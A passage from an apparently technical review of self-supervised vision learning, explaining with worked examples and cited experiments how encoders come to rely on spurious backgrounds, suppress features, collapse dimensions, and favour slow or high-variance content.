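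Suppose the encoder has room for the constant and one more direction. Keeping the background gives the lowest approximation error, $0.56^2 + 0.48^2 = 0.54$, compared with $0.76^2 + 0.48^2 = 0.81$ for keeping the bird type. The representation then lacks the bird type, and no number of labels can recover it.

If the encoder has room for both directions, it scales each by the square root of its eigenvalue. Leaving out the constant, the representation is

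$$h = \left(\sqrt{0.76}\;s,\ \sqrt{0.56}\;b\right)$$

All four groups have different vectors, and a probe that used only the second number would never make a mistake. But suppose the labelled set contains only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. A maximum-margin probe, which leaves the widest possible gap between the two classes, has weights along the line that joins their vectors, so $w = (\sqrt{0.76}, \sqrt{0.56})$. A waterbird on water scores $0.76 + 0.56 = 1.32$. A waterbird on land scores

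$$w \cdot h = 0.56 - 0.76 = -0.20$$

which makes it a landbird. The bird type is present but outweighed.

Ordinary probes are close to this maximum-margin probe. Holstege and colleagues point out that logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin solution as its weight penalty shrinks to zero, provided a linear classifier can separate the training data. Gradient descent without a penalty approaches the same solution. A very heavy penalty instead makes the weights proportional to the difference between the class means. With those weights, if 95% of the labelled birds are on their usual background, a waterbird on land scores $0.56 - 0.9 \times 0.76 = -0.12$ and is still misclassified. With equal numbers in all four groups, the background term vanishes and the score is $0.56$.

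Balanced labels therefore repair the probe, but they can't restore a direction that the encoder dropped. In this noiseless example, even a single labelled waterbird on land would correct the maximum-margin probe. But real representations have many other directions that a probe can use to fit the exceptions. Holstege and colleagues simulated 1,000 examples in which the spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time and had five times the scale of the core feature. With enough coordinates of pure noise, the probe classified the majority by the spurious feature and used the noise to fit the rest. The rare examples then had little effect on how it classified new examples.

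Changing the augmentations can solve both problems. Suppose they alter the background more often, so that the probability of changing only the background rises from 0.08 to 0.20 and the probability of changing nothing falls to 0.58. The background's eigenvalue drops to 0.52, while the class's eigenvalue stays at 0.56. An encoder with one spare direction now keeps the bird's class, and the probe trained only on the majority groups gives a waterbird on land a score of $+0.04$.

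### Correlation in the unlabelled data

Real pretraining data are rarely balanced like this, and correlation makes matters worse. Suppose each view independently changes the apparent bird type with probability 12.6% and the background with probability 6.4%. With four equal groups, this again gives eigenvalues of 0.56 for the class and 0.76 for the background. Now let 95% of the photographs show a bird on its usual background, with both bird types still equally common. The correlation between bird and background within a view, and also across the two views of a pair, is $r = 0.9\sqrt{0.56 \times 0.76} \approx 0.59$. The eigenvalues of the directions that combine $b$ and $s$ solve

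$$(0.56 - \lambda)(0.76 - \lambda) = r^2 (1-\lambda)^2$$

which gives 0.81 and 0.15. The stronger direction is roughly $b + 2.2s$. An encoder that keeps only this direction entangles bird type and background, because the bird types alternate along a single line. The direction that would separate them, roughly $b - 0.8s$, takes large values only on the rare birds. Its eigenvalue of 0.15 makes it an early candidate for being dropped.

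Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*, saw a similar pattern in trained networks. They corrupted CIFAR-10 images with different types of noise and tied the type to the object class in a chosen share of the images. They also avoided augmentations that resemble the corruptions, such as blurring, so the two views of an image usually shared its corruption. They then pretrained a ResNet-50 on these images, fitted a linear probe, and tested it on images with random corruptions. These are the accuracies for four training methods:

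| Method | 95% of images tied | 98% | 99% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52.8% | 42.4% | 36.1% | 30.3% |
| Barlow Twins | 47.8% | 37.7% | 30.4% | 22.1% |
| SimCLR | 44.1% | 36.6% | 29.7% | 23.0% |
| SimSiam | 21.2% | 17.7% | 15.5% | 13.5% |

Chance is 10%. The probe used the same correlated images as the encoder, so some of the decline comes from the labels. But the representation changed too. After the first few directions, its singular values, which measure how much the vectors vary along each direction, fell off faster at 99.5% correlation than at 95%. One would expect this if stronger correlation weakens the directions that distinguish the exceptions. Zhu and colleagues also found that the two views of an image became similar earlier in training when the image followed the correlation than when it broke it.

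### Estimating the connections in real datasets

Hamidieh and colleagues used classifiers to estimate connectivity in real datasets. For each pair of groups, they trained a linear classifier to tell the groups apart from CLIP's representations, then tested it on heavily augmented images. They took its error rate as the probability that augmentation moves a view from one group to the other. They averaged these rates over pairs of groups of each kind:

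| Dataset | Spurious connectivity | Invariant connectivity | Both features differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 25.3% | 11.2% | 7.8% |
| CelebA | 10.4% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| MetaShift | 16.3% | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Coloured MNIST | 31.6% | 8.3% | 6.8% |

MetaShift consists of photos of cats and dogs taken indoors or outdoors, and Coloured MNIST consists of handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with their class. In all four datasets, augmented views from different classes were easier to confuse than augmented views with different values of the spurious feature, as in the four-group graph.

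The measure is indirect, though, because a classifier's error on augmented images reflects both the effect of augmentation and how hard the groups are to tell apart without it. Gulls and sparrows are harder to tell apart than sea and forest, so a classifier may confuse the birds even in unaltered photographs. Hamidieh and colleagues also assume that CLIP extracts every feature needed to distinguish the groups. If CLIP represents backgrounds more strongly than birds, the estimate will overstate spurious connectivity.

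A second set of measurements uses representations from the SimSiam encoders that Hamidieh and colleagues trained on each dataset, so it does not rely on CLIP. On Waterbirds, a classifier distinguishing bird types against the same background had an error rate of 44.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. When distinguishing backgrounds for the same bird type, its error rate was 9.4%. The encoder had thus kept information about the background but almost none about the bird that a linear classifier could use. On CelebA the two error rates were much closer, at 18.9% for hair colour and 15.7% for gender.

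Accuracy on the downstream tasks was also poor for the rare groups. Hamidieh and colleagues fitted their probes to balanced subsets, so correlated labels can't explain these results. SimSiam's worst-group accuracy was 77.5% on CelebA and 80.7% on Coloured MNIST, but 42.3% on MetaShift, where average accuracy was also low at 55.8%. On Spurious CIFAR-10, whose images contain lines whose colour correlates with the class, average accuracy was 75.1% and worst-group accuracy was 43.4%. SimCLR's worst-group accuracies were similar, ranging from 36.5% on Spurious CIFAR-10 to 81.7% on Coloured MNIST.

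Another test used Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes in which the surroundings strongly predict the object. A SimSiam encoder with a probe fitted to a balanced subset classified 79.5% of the original test images correctly. Covering the object's whole bounding box with a uniform colour, which removes its shape as well as its texture, lowered accuracy only to 53.5%. Guessing would give about 7%, so most of that accuracy must have come from the surroundings alone.

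### Balancing the groups before pretraining

With labels, a common remedy is to resample the training images so that rare groups count for more. Hamidieh and colleagues tried this during SimSiam pretraining, using group information that an unlabelled dataset would normally lack. They matched the group proportions of the validation set, discarded images until all groups had the size of the smallest, or repeated images until all had the size of the largest. The balanced probe stayed the same. This table gives the worst-group accuracies:

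| Dataset | Original data | Matched to validation set | Images discarded | Images repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5% | 75.8% | 77.8% | 81.6% |
| Coloured MNIST | 80.7% | 72.0% | 70.1% | 75.4% |
| MetaShift | 42.3% | 38.5% | 46.2% | 45.1% |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 43.4% | 35.2% | 29.0% | 24.1% |
| Waterbirds | 48.3% | 51.3% | 48.8% | 48.0% |

Resampling lowered accuracy in nine of the fifteen cases. No gain exceeded 4.1 points, while one loss was 19 points. Some of these differences are noise, particularly on Spurious CIFAR-10, where the baseline varied by about 9 points.

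In the four-group graph, the background remains the stronger direction even with equal groups, so balancing might not be enough. But the correlated version of the example suggests that balancing should help somewhat, since it strengthens the direction that separates the rare birds. The trial can't settle this because resampling also changed the variety of the data. On Waterbirds, discarding images leaves only 224 for pretraining, 56 in each group. Repeating images keeps all the data, but the encoder is trained repeatedly on the same few rare birds. The trial does show that simple resampling isn't enough to fix the encoder, even when the groups are known. Hamidieh and colleagues then modified the network's later layers during pretraining instead, a method they call LateTVG.

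All these datasets are small for self-supervised learning, and the encoders started from random weights. The theory also concerns the spectral contrastive loss, whereas most of the experiments use SimSiam. The results support the claim that augmentation can favour a spurious feature, but they don't establish how often this happens in encoders pretrained on hundreds of millions of varied images.

### Compared with supervised training

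Supervised encoders had higher worst-group accuracy than self-supervised ones on most of the datasets Hamidieh and colleagues tested, even though self-supervision can't use a shortcut to predict labels it never sees. They trained the supervised encoders from scratch with the same architecture and fitted the same kind of balanced probe. Worst-group accuracy was 83.5% on MetaShift, 79.6% on Spurious CIFAR-10 and 94.9% on Coloured MNIST, all well above SimSiam. The supervised lead was only about 4 points on CelebA, and on Waterbirds the supervised encoder did worse, with 41.1% against 48.3%. Labels help because they identify the core feature, even when a spurious feature is correlated with them.

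The gap shrinks when the pretraining set is larger and more varied. With encoders pretrained on ImageNet, worst-group accuracy on MetaShift was 83.1% for supervised training, 79.7% for SimCLR and 69.5% for SimSiam. On Coloured MNIST, both self-supervised encoders slightly outperformed the supervised one. But ImageNet contains many birds, cats and dogs, so these encoders had already trained on images much like those in the tests. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) gives a supervised example of the same effect. In a cat-versus-dog task where the animals' colour was correlated with their species, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch depended more on colour, while one pretrained on ImageNet depended more on species.

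The best-known result in favour of self-supervision concerns class imbalance rather than spurious correlation. In *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2021) made some classes much rarer than others, down to 1/400 of the most frequent class in one version of ImageNet. They compared encoders pretrained on these datasets with encoders pretrained on balanced datasets of the same size. In every configuration, self-supervised encoders (SimSiam on CIFAR-10, and the contrastive method MoCo v2 on ImageNet) lost less accuracy from the imbalance than supervised ones. The supervised encoders could still be more accurate on the original classes when data were plentiful.

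To explain this, Liu and colleagues constructed a problem with two frequent classes and a rare one. A direction $e_1$ separates the frequent classes, while recognising the rare class requires another direction, $e_2$. Images within the frequent classes also vary along $e_2$, but this variation doesn't help to tell those classes apart. Liu and colleagues prove that a supervised linear network learns almost nothing of $e_2$ from the frequent classes and fits the few rare examples through noise, whereas a self-supervised one learns both directions. In this problem, the frequent classes vary more along $e_2$ than along $e_1$, so the feature needed to recognise the rare class is a strong one.

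The same mechanism can produce the failure on Waterbirds. Self-supervision keeps strong directions whether or not they are relevant to the labels, which helps if the rare class depends on one of them but hurts if one is a background that competes with the bird. Liu and colleagues also fitted their linear probes on the full balanced training sets, so the labels did not tie the classes to any spurious feature.

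Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, studied a feature correlated with the labels. They assigned a symbol to each of five chest conditions and stamped symbols onto 90% of their training X-rays. On nine in ten of the stamped images, the symbols matched the patient's conditions, and on the rest they marked the conditions the patient did not have. They trained one ResNet-50 on the labels to predict the conditions, and another to match each X-ray with its written report, as in CLIP. Both networks started from ImageNet weights. Palepu and Beam then fine-tuned both on about 2,200 clean X-rays from another collection.

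The performance measure is the AUC, the probability that a model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. On clean test images, the two fine-tuned networks performed almost equally, with AUCs of 0.814 for the supervised network and 0.804 for the image-text network. On images where only patients *without* the condition had its symbol, the supervised network's AUC was 0.012, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. The image-text network's AUC was 0.648.

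The difference is large, but the encoders may not account for all of it. Before fine-tuning, the image-text model had an AUC of 0.165 on the same adversarial images, so it had learned the symbols too. Fine-tuning gave it a new output layer, trained only on clean X-rays. The supervised network kept the output layer that had learned to use the symbols, and training on clean images does little to remove that reliance because the symbols never appear in them. Giving both encoders new output layers would show how much of the advantage comes from pretraining. The image-text model also learned from reports, which provide a richer training signal than five labels. Methods such as SimCLR, which learn from images and augmentations alone, lack that signal, so the result is weak evidence about them.

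### Evidence from large encoders

More recent tests use encoders at deployed scale. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 frozen encoders for a spurious feature, the barely visible traces that cameras and file compression leave in the pixels. They classified each ImageNet test image by its nearest neighbours among the training images. They then gave training images of the correct class one JPEG setting and all other training images another, and checked whether the predicted class depended on which group had the same setting as the test image.

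Image-text encoders such as CLIP were the most sensitive, followed by some supervised ones. Self-supervised encoders, including DINOv2 and MoCo v3, were the least sensitive. CLIP and DINOv2 also differed on camera type. With a CLIP encoder, 70% of an image's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 54% with a DINOv2 encoder. Ramos and colleagues attribute the difference to the strong augmentations in self-supervised training, and found that adding augmentations to CLIP-style training reduced the traces.

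Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, tested the causes separately. They recompressed the ImageNet training images so that the JPEG setting predicted the class to a chosen degree, then trained supervised networks on the results. A stronger correlation made the networks more sensitive to compression and less accurate on the original test images. Next, they trained networks with CLIP's loss on three sets of 6.4 million captioned web images, selected so that the correlation between camera settings and caption topic varied between sets. A stronger correlation again interfered more with recognition. Finally, they varied the augmentations for a supervised ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet. Combining random recolouring, blurring and conversion to greyscale greatly reduced its sensitivity to both compression and camera traces. DINOv2 uses the same augmentations.

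None of these controlled experiments trained an encoder on images alone, but their results match the four-group graph in that correlation in the data strengthens a shortcut, and augmentations that disturb the shortcut weaken it. DINOv2's robustness to camera traces doesn't necessarily extend to backgrounds, because blurring and recolouring alter the fine pixel patterns that a camera leaves but don't change whether the background is a forest or a sea.

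The evidence on backgrounds is more limited. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) includes a Waterbirds test similar to the example with only majority groups, because its training sets contain one image per class. With randomly chosen photographs, average accuracy was 57.1% for DINOv2, 67.4% for MoCo v3 and 71.9% for CLIP. One photograph per class is very little to train a classifier on, even without misleading backgrounds, so the low scores can't be attributed to the backgrounds alone. Separate accuracies for the four groups would show whether the errors are mainly on birds pictured outside their usual habitat.

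## How training objectives drop features that later tasks need

An encoder can also lose a feature that has no correlation with anything else in the data. If an easier feature is enough to solve the training task, the encoder may never learn the harder one, which is called feature suppression. For example, it may represent the trees in the background of a photo but not the gull's bill, even if both views show the bill clearly.

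Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, give a formal definition. Let $\mu(\cdot \mid z)$ be the distribution of the encoder's vectors when one feature has the value $z$ and all other features vary freely. The encoder suppresses that feature if

$$\mu(\cdot \mid z) = \mu(\cdot \mid \bar z)$$

for every pair of values $z$ and $\bar z$. It distinguishes the feature if the vectors for different values never overlap. Many real encoders are somewhere in between.

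The definition of feature suppression doesn't specify a cause, so it also covers deliberate invariance. For example, random recolouring removes plumage colour even when a later task needs it. Retraining without the easy feature would distinguish the two cases, because a feature that the easy one had suppressed should then appear in the representation, but a feature that augmentation destroys would still be missing.

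In complete collapse, the encoder gives every input the same vector. In dimensional collapse, the vectors vary along only some of the available dimensions. Even an encoder that uses every dimension can suppress the feature that a task needs.

### Experiments with planted features

Measuring suppression is easier if one knows which features compete. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, therefore built datasets with planted features. In one of them, each image showed two handwritten digits on a canvas of 112 × 112 pixels. One digit always measured 20 × 20 pixels, and the other was up to four times as wide and high. They pretrained a ResNet-18 with random cropping, then fitted linear probes on images with a single digit. These are the probe accuracies for the small digit, with two settings of SimCLR's temperature $\tau$:

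| Size of the other digit | Supervised | SimCLR, $\tau = 0.2$ | SimCLR, $\tau = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 99.1% | 98.7% | 97.8% |
| 40 × 40 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.2% |
| 50 × 50 | 99.2% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| 60 × 60 | 99.1% | 24.9% | 88.5% |
| 80 × 80 | 99.0% | 20.3% | 39.9% |

An untrained network scores about 16.5%, so in the worst cases SimCLR had learned almost nothing about the small digit. Accuracy on the other digit stayed above 97% throughout. SimCLR still reached about 99% after training on images with eight digits of equal size, so the number of objects didn't cause the failure.

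Chen and colleagues made another dataset by copying one handwritten digit onto nine fixed places in each ImageNet image. They varied how many different digit images they used. The more they used, the better a digit identified its photograph. As this number increased, probe accuracy rose on the digits but fell sharply on the ImageNet classes. A supervised network's accuracy on the classes hardly changed.

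The last dataset shows that a few bits of shared information can suppress other features. Chen and colleagues supplemented each image's red, green and blue channels with channels that each held a single random bit, repeated at every pixel. Augmentation did not change these added channels. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits lowered probe accuracy to the level expected of an encoder that ignored the colour channels. Other contrastive losses and batch sizes didn't prevent this, and a preliminary test of BYOL, a method without negatives, also showed suppression.

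So few bits are enough because SimCLR only has to find the matching view among the images in a batch. Fifteen bits give 32,768 possible codes, so in a batch of 1,024 images only about 3% share their code with another image. An encoder that stores only the code can solve almost the whole task. With five bits, each image would share its code with about 32 others, and the encoder would need the picture to tell them apart. Images share codes more often in larger batches, but each extra bit doubles the batch size needed for the same rate of sharing. Chen and colleagues estimate that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images.

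The ResNet in Saunshi and colleagues' experiment did not use the few pixels that identified each image. Here the added bits fill whole channels, which probably makes them much easier for a convolutional network to read. The bits had far less effect on a variational autoencoder, a generative model that has to reconstruct the image. Reproducing the bits does not reduce its error on the other pixels.

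As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, these datasets are not fully realistic. Ordinary photographs don't contain a code that stays the same under every augmentation. But colour plays a similar role, because two crops of one photograph tend to have the same colour distribution. This is why SimCLR's representations are much worse without random recolouring.

### Harder training pairs can trade one feature for another

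An encoder can suppress a feature even when training has reached the lowest possible loss. Robinson and colleagues prove this for images made up of independent features, each spread uniformly over a sphere of the same dimension as the embedding. With unlimited negatives, the contrastive loss is lowest when the two views of an image have the same vector and the vectors of all images cover the sphere evenly. An encoder that outputs only the colour feature meets both conditions, and so does one that outputs only the shape, so both reach the same minimum loss.

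Changing the negatives can change which feature the encoder needs. If all the images in a comparison have the same colour, colour no longer helps to find the matching view. Robinson and colleagues tested this on images that each had one of ten colours, one of ten shapes and one of ten textures. They made the task harder by lowering the temperature, which gives more weight to the most similar negatives, and by sampling more of those negatives. Encoders trained on the easy version represented colour well but shape and texture badly. Encoders trained on the hard version represented shape and texture better and colour worse. A second theorem explains why colour got worse. If all the inputs in a comparison share a feature, any encoder that minimises the loss suppresses that feature.

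Robinson and colleagues also trained 33 encoders with different settings on these images. Those with lower training loss tended to recognise colour better but shape and texture worse. Choosing the encoder with the lowest loss would therefore tend to favour one that recognises shape poorly. Their remedy, implicit feature modification, perturbs the embeddings during training to weaken the features the encoder already relies on.

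Training can sometimes improve one feature a lot while making another only slightly worse. In Chen and colleagues' test with a 60 × 60 digit, lowering the temperature raised accuracy on the small digit from 24.9% to 88.5% and reduced accuracy on the large digit by less than one percentage point.

### Why training ends up with the easy features

If many encoders have the lowest loss, the training procedure determines which one is learned. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, analyse this for a linear encoder and the spectral contrastive loss. In the basic version of their model, augmentation leaves every feature intact, so the loss alone doesn't rank the features. They prove that, of the encoders with the lowest loss, the one with the smallest weights keeps the features with the largest variance.

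Each output must have the same variance, which is 1 in this example. A feature with a variance of 1 needs a squared weight of 1, but a feature with a variance of 0.64 needs a squared weight of $1/0.64 \approx 1.6$. If there are more features than outputs, dropping the features that vary least keeps the weights smallest, even if one of those features determines the class.

Gradient descent matched this prediction in simulations of the linear model, where the class feature disappeared once a competing feature had higher variance. It is less certain whether deep networks also find solutions with small weights, because researchers still disagree about which kind of simplicity gradient descent favours in such problems.

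The theory suggests that a larger embedding should help. Xue and colleagues added one random bit to CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and trained ResNet-18 encoders of different widths. Accuracy on the 100 classes rose from 11.7% for the narrowest network to 38.5% for the widest. However, wider networks also have more capacity, so the larger embedding may not explain the whole gain.

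In other cases a larger embedding does not help. Xue and colleagues prove this for data where nearly every image has its own irrelevant feature, and where augmentation slightly alters the class feature but not the irrelevant one. The encoder with the smallest weights then suppresses the class feature, however large its embedding is. Images with distinctive backgrounds that survive cropping come close to meeting these conditions, and the remedy is again to use augmentations that alter the background.

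Labels can cause a related fault. Supervised contrastive learning treats any two images of the same class as a positive pair, and this can lead to class collapse, where the representation no longer separates subclasses within a class. The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 also form 20 broad categories, so one can measure both kinds of accuracy. These are the results with the random bit added:

| Training | 20 broad categories | 100 classes |
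|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive, using the 20 categories | 61.1% | 28.1% |
| Unsupervised contrastive | 52.3% | 34.1% |
| Both losses together | 63.9% | 35.7% |

Class collapse can develop late in training. When Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 broad categories, without the random bit, probe accuracy on the 100 classes rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, while accuracy on the broad categories did not decline. Further training on the same objective had removed distinctions the network had already learned.

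### Dimensional collapse

SimCLR computes its loss on the output of the projector, a small network that takes the representation as input and that users discard after training. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained SimCLR on ImageNet with a projector that outputs 128 numbers, then computed the covariance matrix of these outputs over the validation images. Several of its singular values were practically zero, so the outputs didn't fill all 128 dimensions, even though the loss pushes the outputs for different images apart.

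One cause is strong augmentation. Take an encoder with a single linear layer, $z = Wx$, and augmentation that adds noise to $x$. Jing and colleagues show that the weights change during training according to

$$\dot W = W X, \qquad X = \hat\Sigma_0 - \hat\Sigma_1$$

where $\hat\Sigma_0$ measures how much different images vary and $\hat\Sigma_1$ how much the two views of one image vary, both weighted by their influence on the loss. If $X$ stays fixed, the weight along one of its eigenvectors is multiplied by $e^{xt}$ after time $t$, where $x$ is the eigenvalue. When augmentation varies more than the images do along some direction, $x$ is negative and the weight shrinks towards zero. With $x = -0.5$, less than 1% of it is left at $t = 10$. This is how deliberate invariance comes about in a linear network. If random recolouring changes the colours more than photographs differ in colour, the encoder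 loses the colour direction.

Collapse can also happen with weak augmentation if the network has more than one layer. In a network with two linear layers, the layers align during training, so each direction has one strength in the first layer, $\sigma_1$, and another in the second, $\sigma_2$. They grow according to

$$\dot\sigma_1 = \sigma_1\sigma_2^2\,x, \qquad \dot\sigma_2 = \sigma_2\sigma_1^2\,x$$

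with a positive $x$. If both strengths are equal, this becomes $\dot\sigma = x\sigma^3$, so a strong direction grows much faster than a weak one.

Suppose two directions have the same $x$, but one starts at $\sigma = 0.1$ and the other at $0.05$. Each grows according to $1/\sigma^2 = 1/\sigma_0^2 - 2xt$, where $\sigma_0$ is its starting value. When the first direction reaches 1, the second has only reached 0.058. The network multiplies its input by $\sigma^2$ along each direction, so the ratio between the two multipliers has grown from 4 to about 300. Once the first direction separates the images, the negatives also have less weight in the loss. This reduces $X$, and the second direction may never catch up.

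These dynamics could suppress a feature that starts out weak. But a collapsed dimension may contain nothing that any task needs, and a representation can be useful without using all its dimensions.

The projector determines where the collapse happens. When Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR without one, the representation itself collapsed, and a linear probe on ImageNet scored 51.5%. A linear projector raised this to 61.1%, and a two-layer nonlinear one to 66.5%. According to *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), the representation before the projector doesn't collapse, while the vectors after it collapse to different degrees depending on the method. Jing and colleagues say their theory can't fully explain why a nonlinear projector has this effect. The projector may also change which features survive, so avoiding collapse may not account for the entire gain.

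### The assumption of equal clusters

Many methods avoid collapse by spreading the vectors out, which can favour features that divide the data evenly. *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (Assran, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) shows that several such methods are variants of K-means, a clustering algorithm that works best when clusters have similar sizes. These methods include VICReg, which, like Barlow Twins, keeps the outputs varied and uncorrelated. With some further assumptions, the result also covers SimCLR.

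The preference is easiest to see in Masked Siamese Networks (MSN), which assign each view to a set of clusters and minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H(p_n^+, p_n) - \lambda H(\bar p)$$

Here $p_n$ and $p_n^+$ are the cluster probabilities for two views of image $n$, and their cross-entropy $H(p_n^+, p_n)$ is low when both views confidently belong to the same cluster. The batch average of these probabilities is $\bar p$, and its entropy $H(\bar p)$ is highest when all clusters are equally large. With two clusters, a feature that splits the batch in half gives an entropy of 1 bit, while a feature that picks out 5% of the images gives 0.29 bits. The loss therefore favours the even split, whichever feature a later task needs.

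To test this, Assran and colleagues pretrained encoders on ImageNet with two kinds of batches. Balanced batches contained images from 960 classes, while imbalanced batches contained only 8 classes for SimCLR and 2 for VICReg and MSN. Over the full training run, each image was equally likely to appear under both schemes. A feature that identifies the class can't divide a batch into many equal groups when the batch contains so few classes. With imbalanced batches, ImageNet probe accuracy fell by 11.2 points for SimCLR and 17.7 points for both MSN and VICReg. It fell by only 0.1 points for a masked autoencoder and 0.8 for data2vec, neither of which uses batch statistics to spread the vectors. Depth estimation scores changed by less than 2 points for all five methods, so the imbalanced batches mainly damaged features that distinguish kinds of objects.

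Even mild imbalance can have a visible effect. Assran and colleagues placed a handwritten digit in the corner of each greyscale CIFAR-10 image and made the most common digit about three times as frequent as the rarest. When MSN was trained to favour clusters of equal size, as it usually is, an image's nearest neighbours showed different digits. When it was trained to favour cluster sizes that matched the digits' actual distribution, the neighbours showed the same digit. They illustrate this with example images, so it isn't clear how completely the digit was suppressed.

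The uniform assumption lowered accuracy less on naturally imbalanced data. Assran and colleagues pretrained on iNaturalist 2018, which has about 430,000 photographs of plants and animals from 8,142 species, many of them rare. Replacing the uniform assumption with the true species frequencies raised accuracy on the same species from 29.1% to 32.1%. A general long-tailed distribution, which needs no knowledge of the species, raised it to 30.1%. Using that distribution with the balanced ImageNet data lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy from 81.7% to 63.8%.

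Liu and colleagues had found self-supervised encoders more robust to imbalance than supervised ones. The two results are compatible, because a self-supervised encoder can lose less performance to imbalance than a supervised one and still perform worse than it would with a better-matched objective.

### The preference for slowly changing content

In video, successive frames can take the place of augmented views. The search for features that change slowly from frame to frame goes back at least to slow feature analysis in 2002, as *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) recounts. The more recent joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) trains an encoder together with a predictor. The predictor estimates the representation of the next frame, or of a hidden part of the input, instead of its pixels.

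A joint embedding predictive architecture predicts representations instead of raw inputs. This lets its encoder leave out unpredictable detail, but the encoder can also leave out nearly everything that moves. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) shows this with a solution that reduces every term of the loss to zero. Each video has a background of random noise that stays the same in all frames. The encoder copies values from this noise and the predictor outputs its input unchanged, so the prediction is perfect. Because the noise differs between videos, the representations also vary and have uncorrelated components, which satisfies the terms that prevent collapse. The loss therefore doesn't require the encoder to represent a moving object.

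Trained networks behaved in much the same way. Sobal and colleagues trained models on videos of a dot moving in a square, then tested whether a linear probe could recover the dot's position from their representations. JEPAs trained with VICReg's or SimCLR's loss did well when the background noise changed in every frame but failed when it stayed the same. A model trained to reconstruct pixels did well with both kinds of noise, as long as the noise was no more than 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

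In a second experiment, each video had three dots. The predictor received the movements of one dot as an input, another moved unpredictably, and the last stayed still. This table gives the typical error in each dot's position (the root mean square), in a square with sides of length 1:

| Method | Known movement | Unpredictable movement | Stationary |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg loss | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
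| JEPA with SimCLR loss | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Supervised | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |

The VICReg version located the dot with known movement less accurately than an untrained network did, even though that dot was fully predictable. Encoding the stationary dot was enough to keep the loss low. Limited capacity can't explain the result, since the representation had 512 numbers for three positions.

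Sobal and colleagues used toy videos and tested only two losses, but their results suggest that a model trained on dashcam footage might also represent the clouds and neglect the traffic. Levy (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, gives a reason to expect less damage there. The colour of a traffic light is hard to predict, but it helps to predict whether the cars will stop, so an encoder that represents the cars can reduce its error by representing the light as well. In Levy's controlled experiments, encoders could represent unpredictable features better when those features helped to predict others. This could not happen in Sobal and colleagues' videos, because the dots moved independently.

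### Reconstruction and high-variance detail

Reconstruction did well with both the random bits and the moving dots, but its loss gives more weight to features that change many pixels. For a linear encoder and decoder, the best solution is principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the pixels vary most.

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested whether the directions with the most pixel variance are the ones needed for recognition. They computed the principal components of Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and made two filtered versions of the images. One kept the top components, which account for 90% of the pixel variance, and the other kept the bottom components, which account for only 20%. A ResNet-9 trained and tested on the top components reached 45% accuracy, while one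 trained and tested on the bottom components reached 55%. To a person, the top version looks much more like the original, but it was less useful for classification.

How well features learned for reconstruction serve classification depends on the images. On datasets without backgrounds, a linear encoder that was optimal for reconstruction also worked well for classification, even when its representation was only 20% as large as the input. On Tiny ImageNet, the match between the two tasks improved only in proportion to the size of the representation, and was complete only when the representation was as large as the input.

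Deep autoencoders can still learn the weak directions, but they learn them last. This may be why masked autoencoders keep improving on recognition long after their reconstructions look good. The reconstruction error also doesn't measure how well a model has learned these directions. Balestriero and LeCun found models with the same error whose accuracy on ten ImageNet classes ranged from 50% to almost 90%.

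When parts of the image are hidden, the model has to infer the missing content. Balestriero and LeCun prove that this masking can align reconstruction better with recognition, whereas adding Gaussian noise to the pixels can't. The benefit depends on the dataset and on the shape and size of the hidden areas. Masking doesn't remove the problem entirely. Balestriero and LeCun cite an ImageNet accuracy of about 70% for a masked autoencoder without fine-tuning and 84% with it, so much of what recognition needs is missing from the representation or not available to a linear probe.

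### LeJEPA and the case for an even spread

When the later tasks are unknown, one option is to arrange the embeddings to limit the worst-case error on those tasks. Balestriero and LeCun (2025) argue in *LeJEPA* that the best arrangement for this is an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same variance in every direction. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) summarises their theorem as showing that, among embeddings with the same total variance, the isotropic Gaussian has the lowest bias for linear, kernel and nearest-neighbour probes.

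The linear case follows from the weight penalty in Holstege and colleagues' formula, where the penalty for relying on a direction with variance $\lambda_j$ is proportional to $1/\lambda_j$. Suppose two directions have a total variance of 2. If the variances are 1.8 and 0.2, the penalty is 5 for a task that depends on the weaker direction and 0.56 for one that depends on the stronger. If both variances are 1, the penalty is 1 for either task. An even spread therefore protects against outweighed features but makes some other tasks slightly harder. Equal variances don't require a Gaussian, but the theorem also covers nonlinear probes, which depend on the shape of the distribution.

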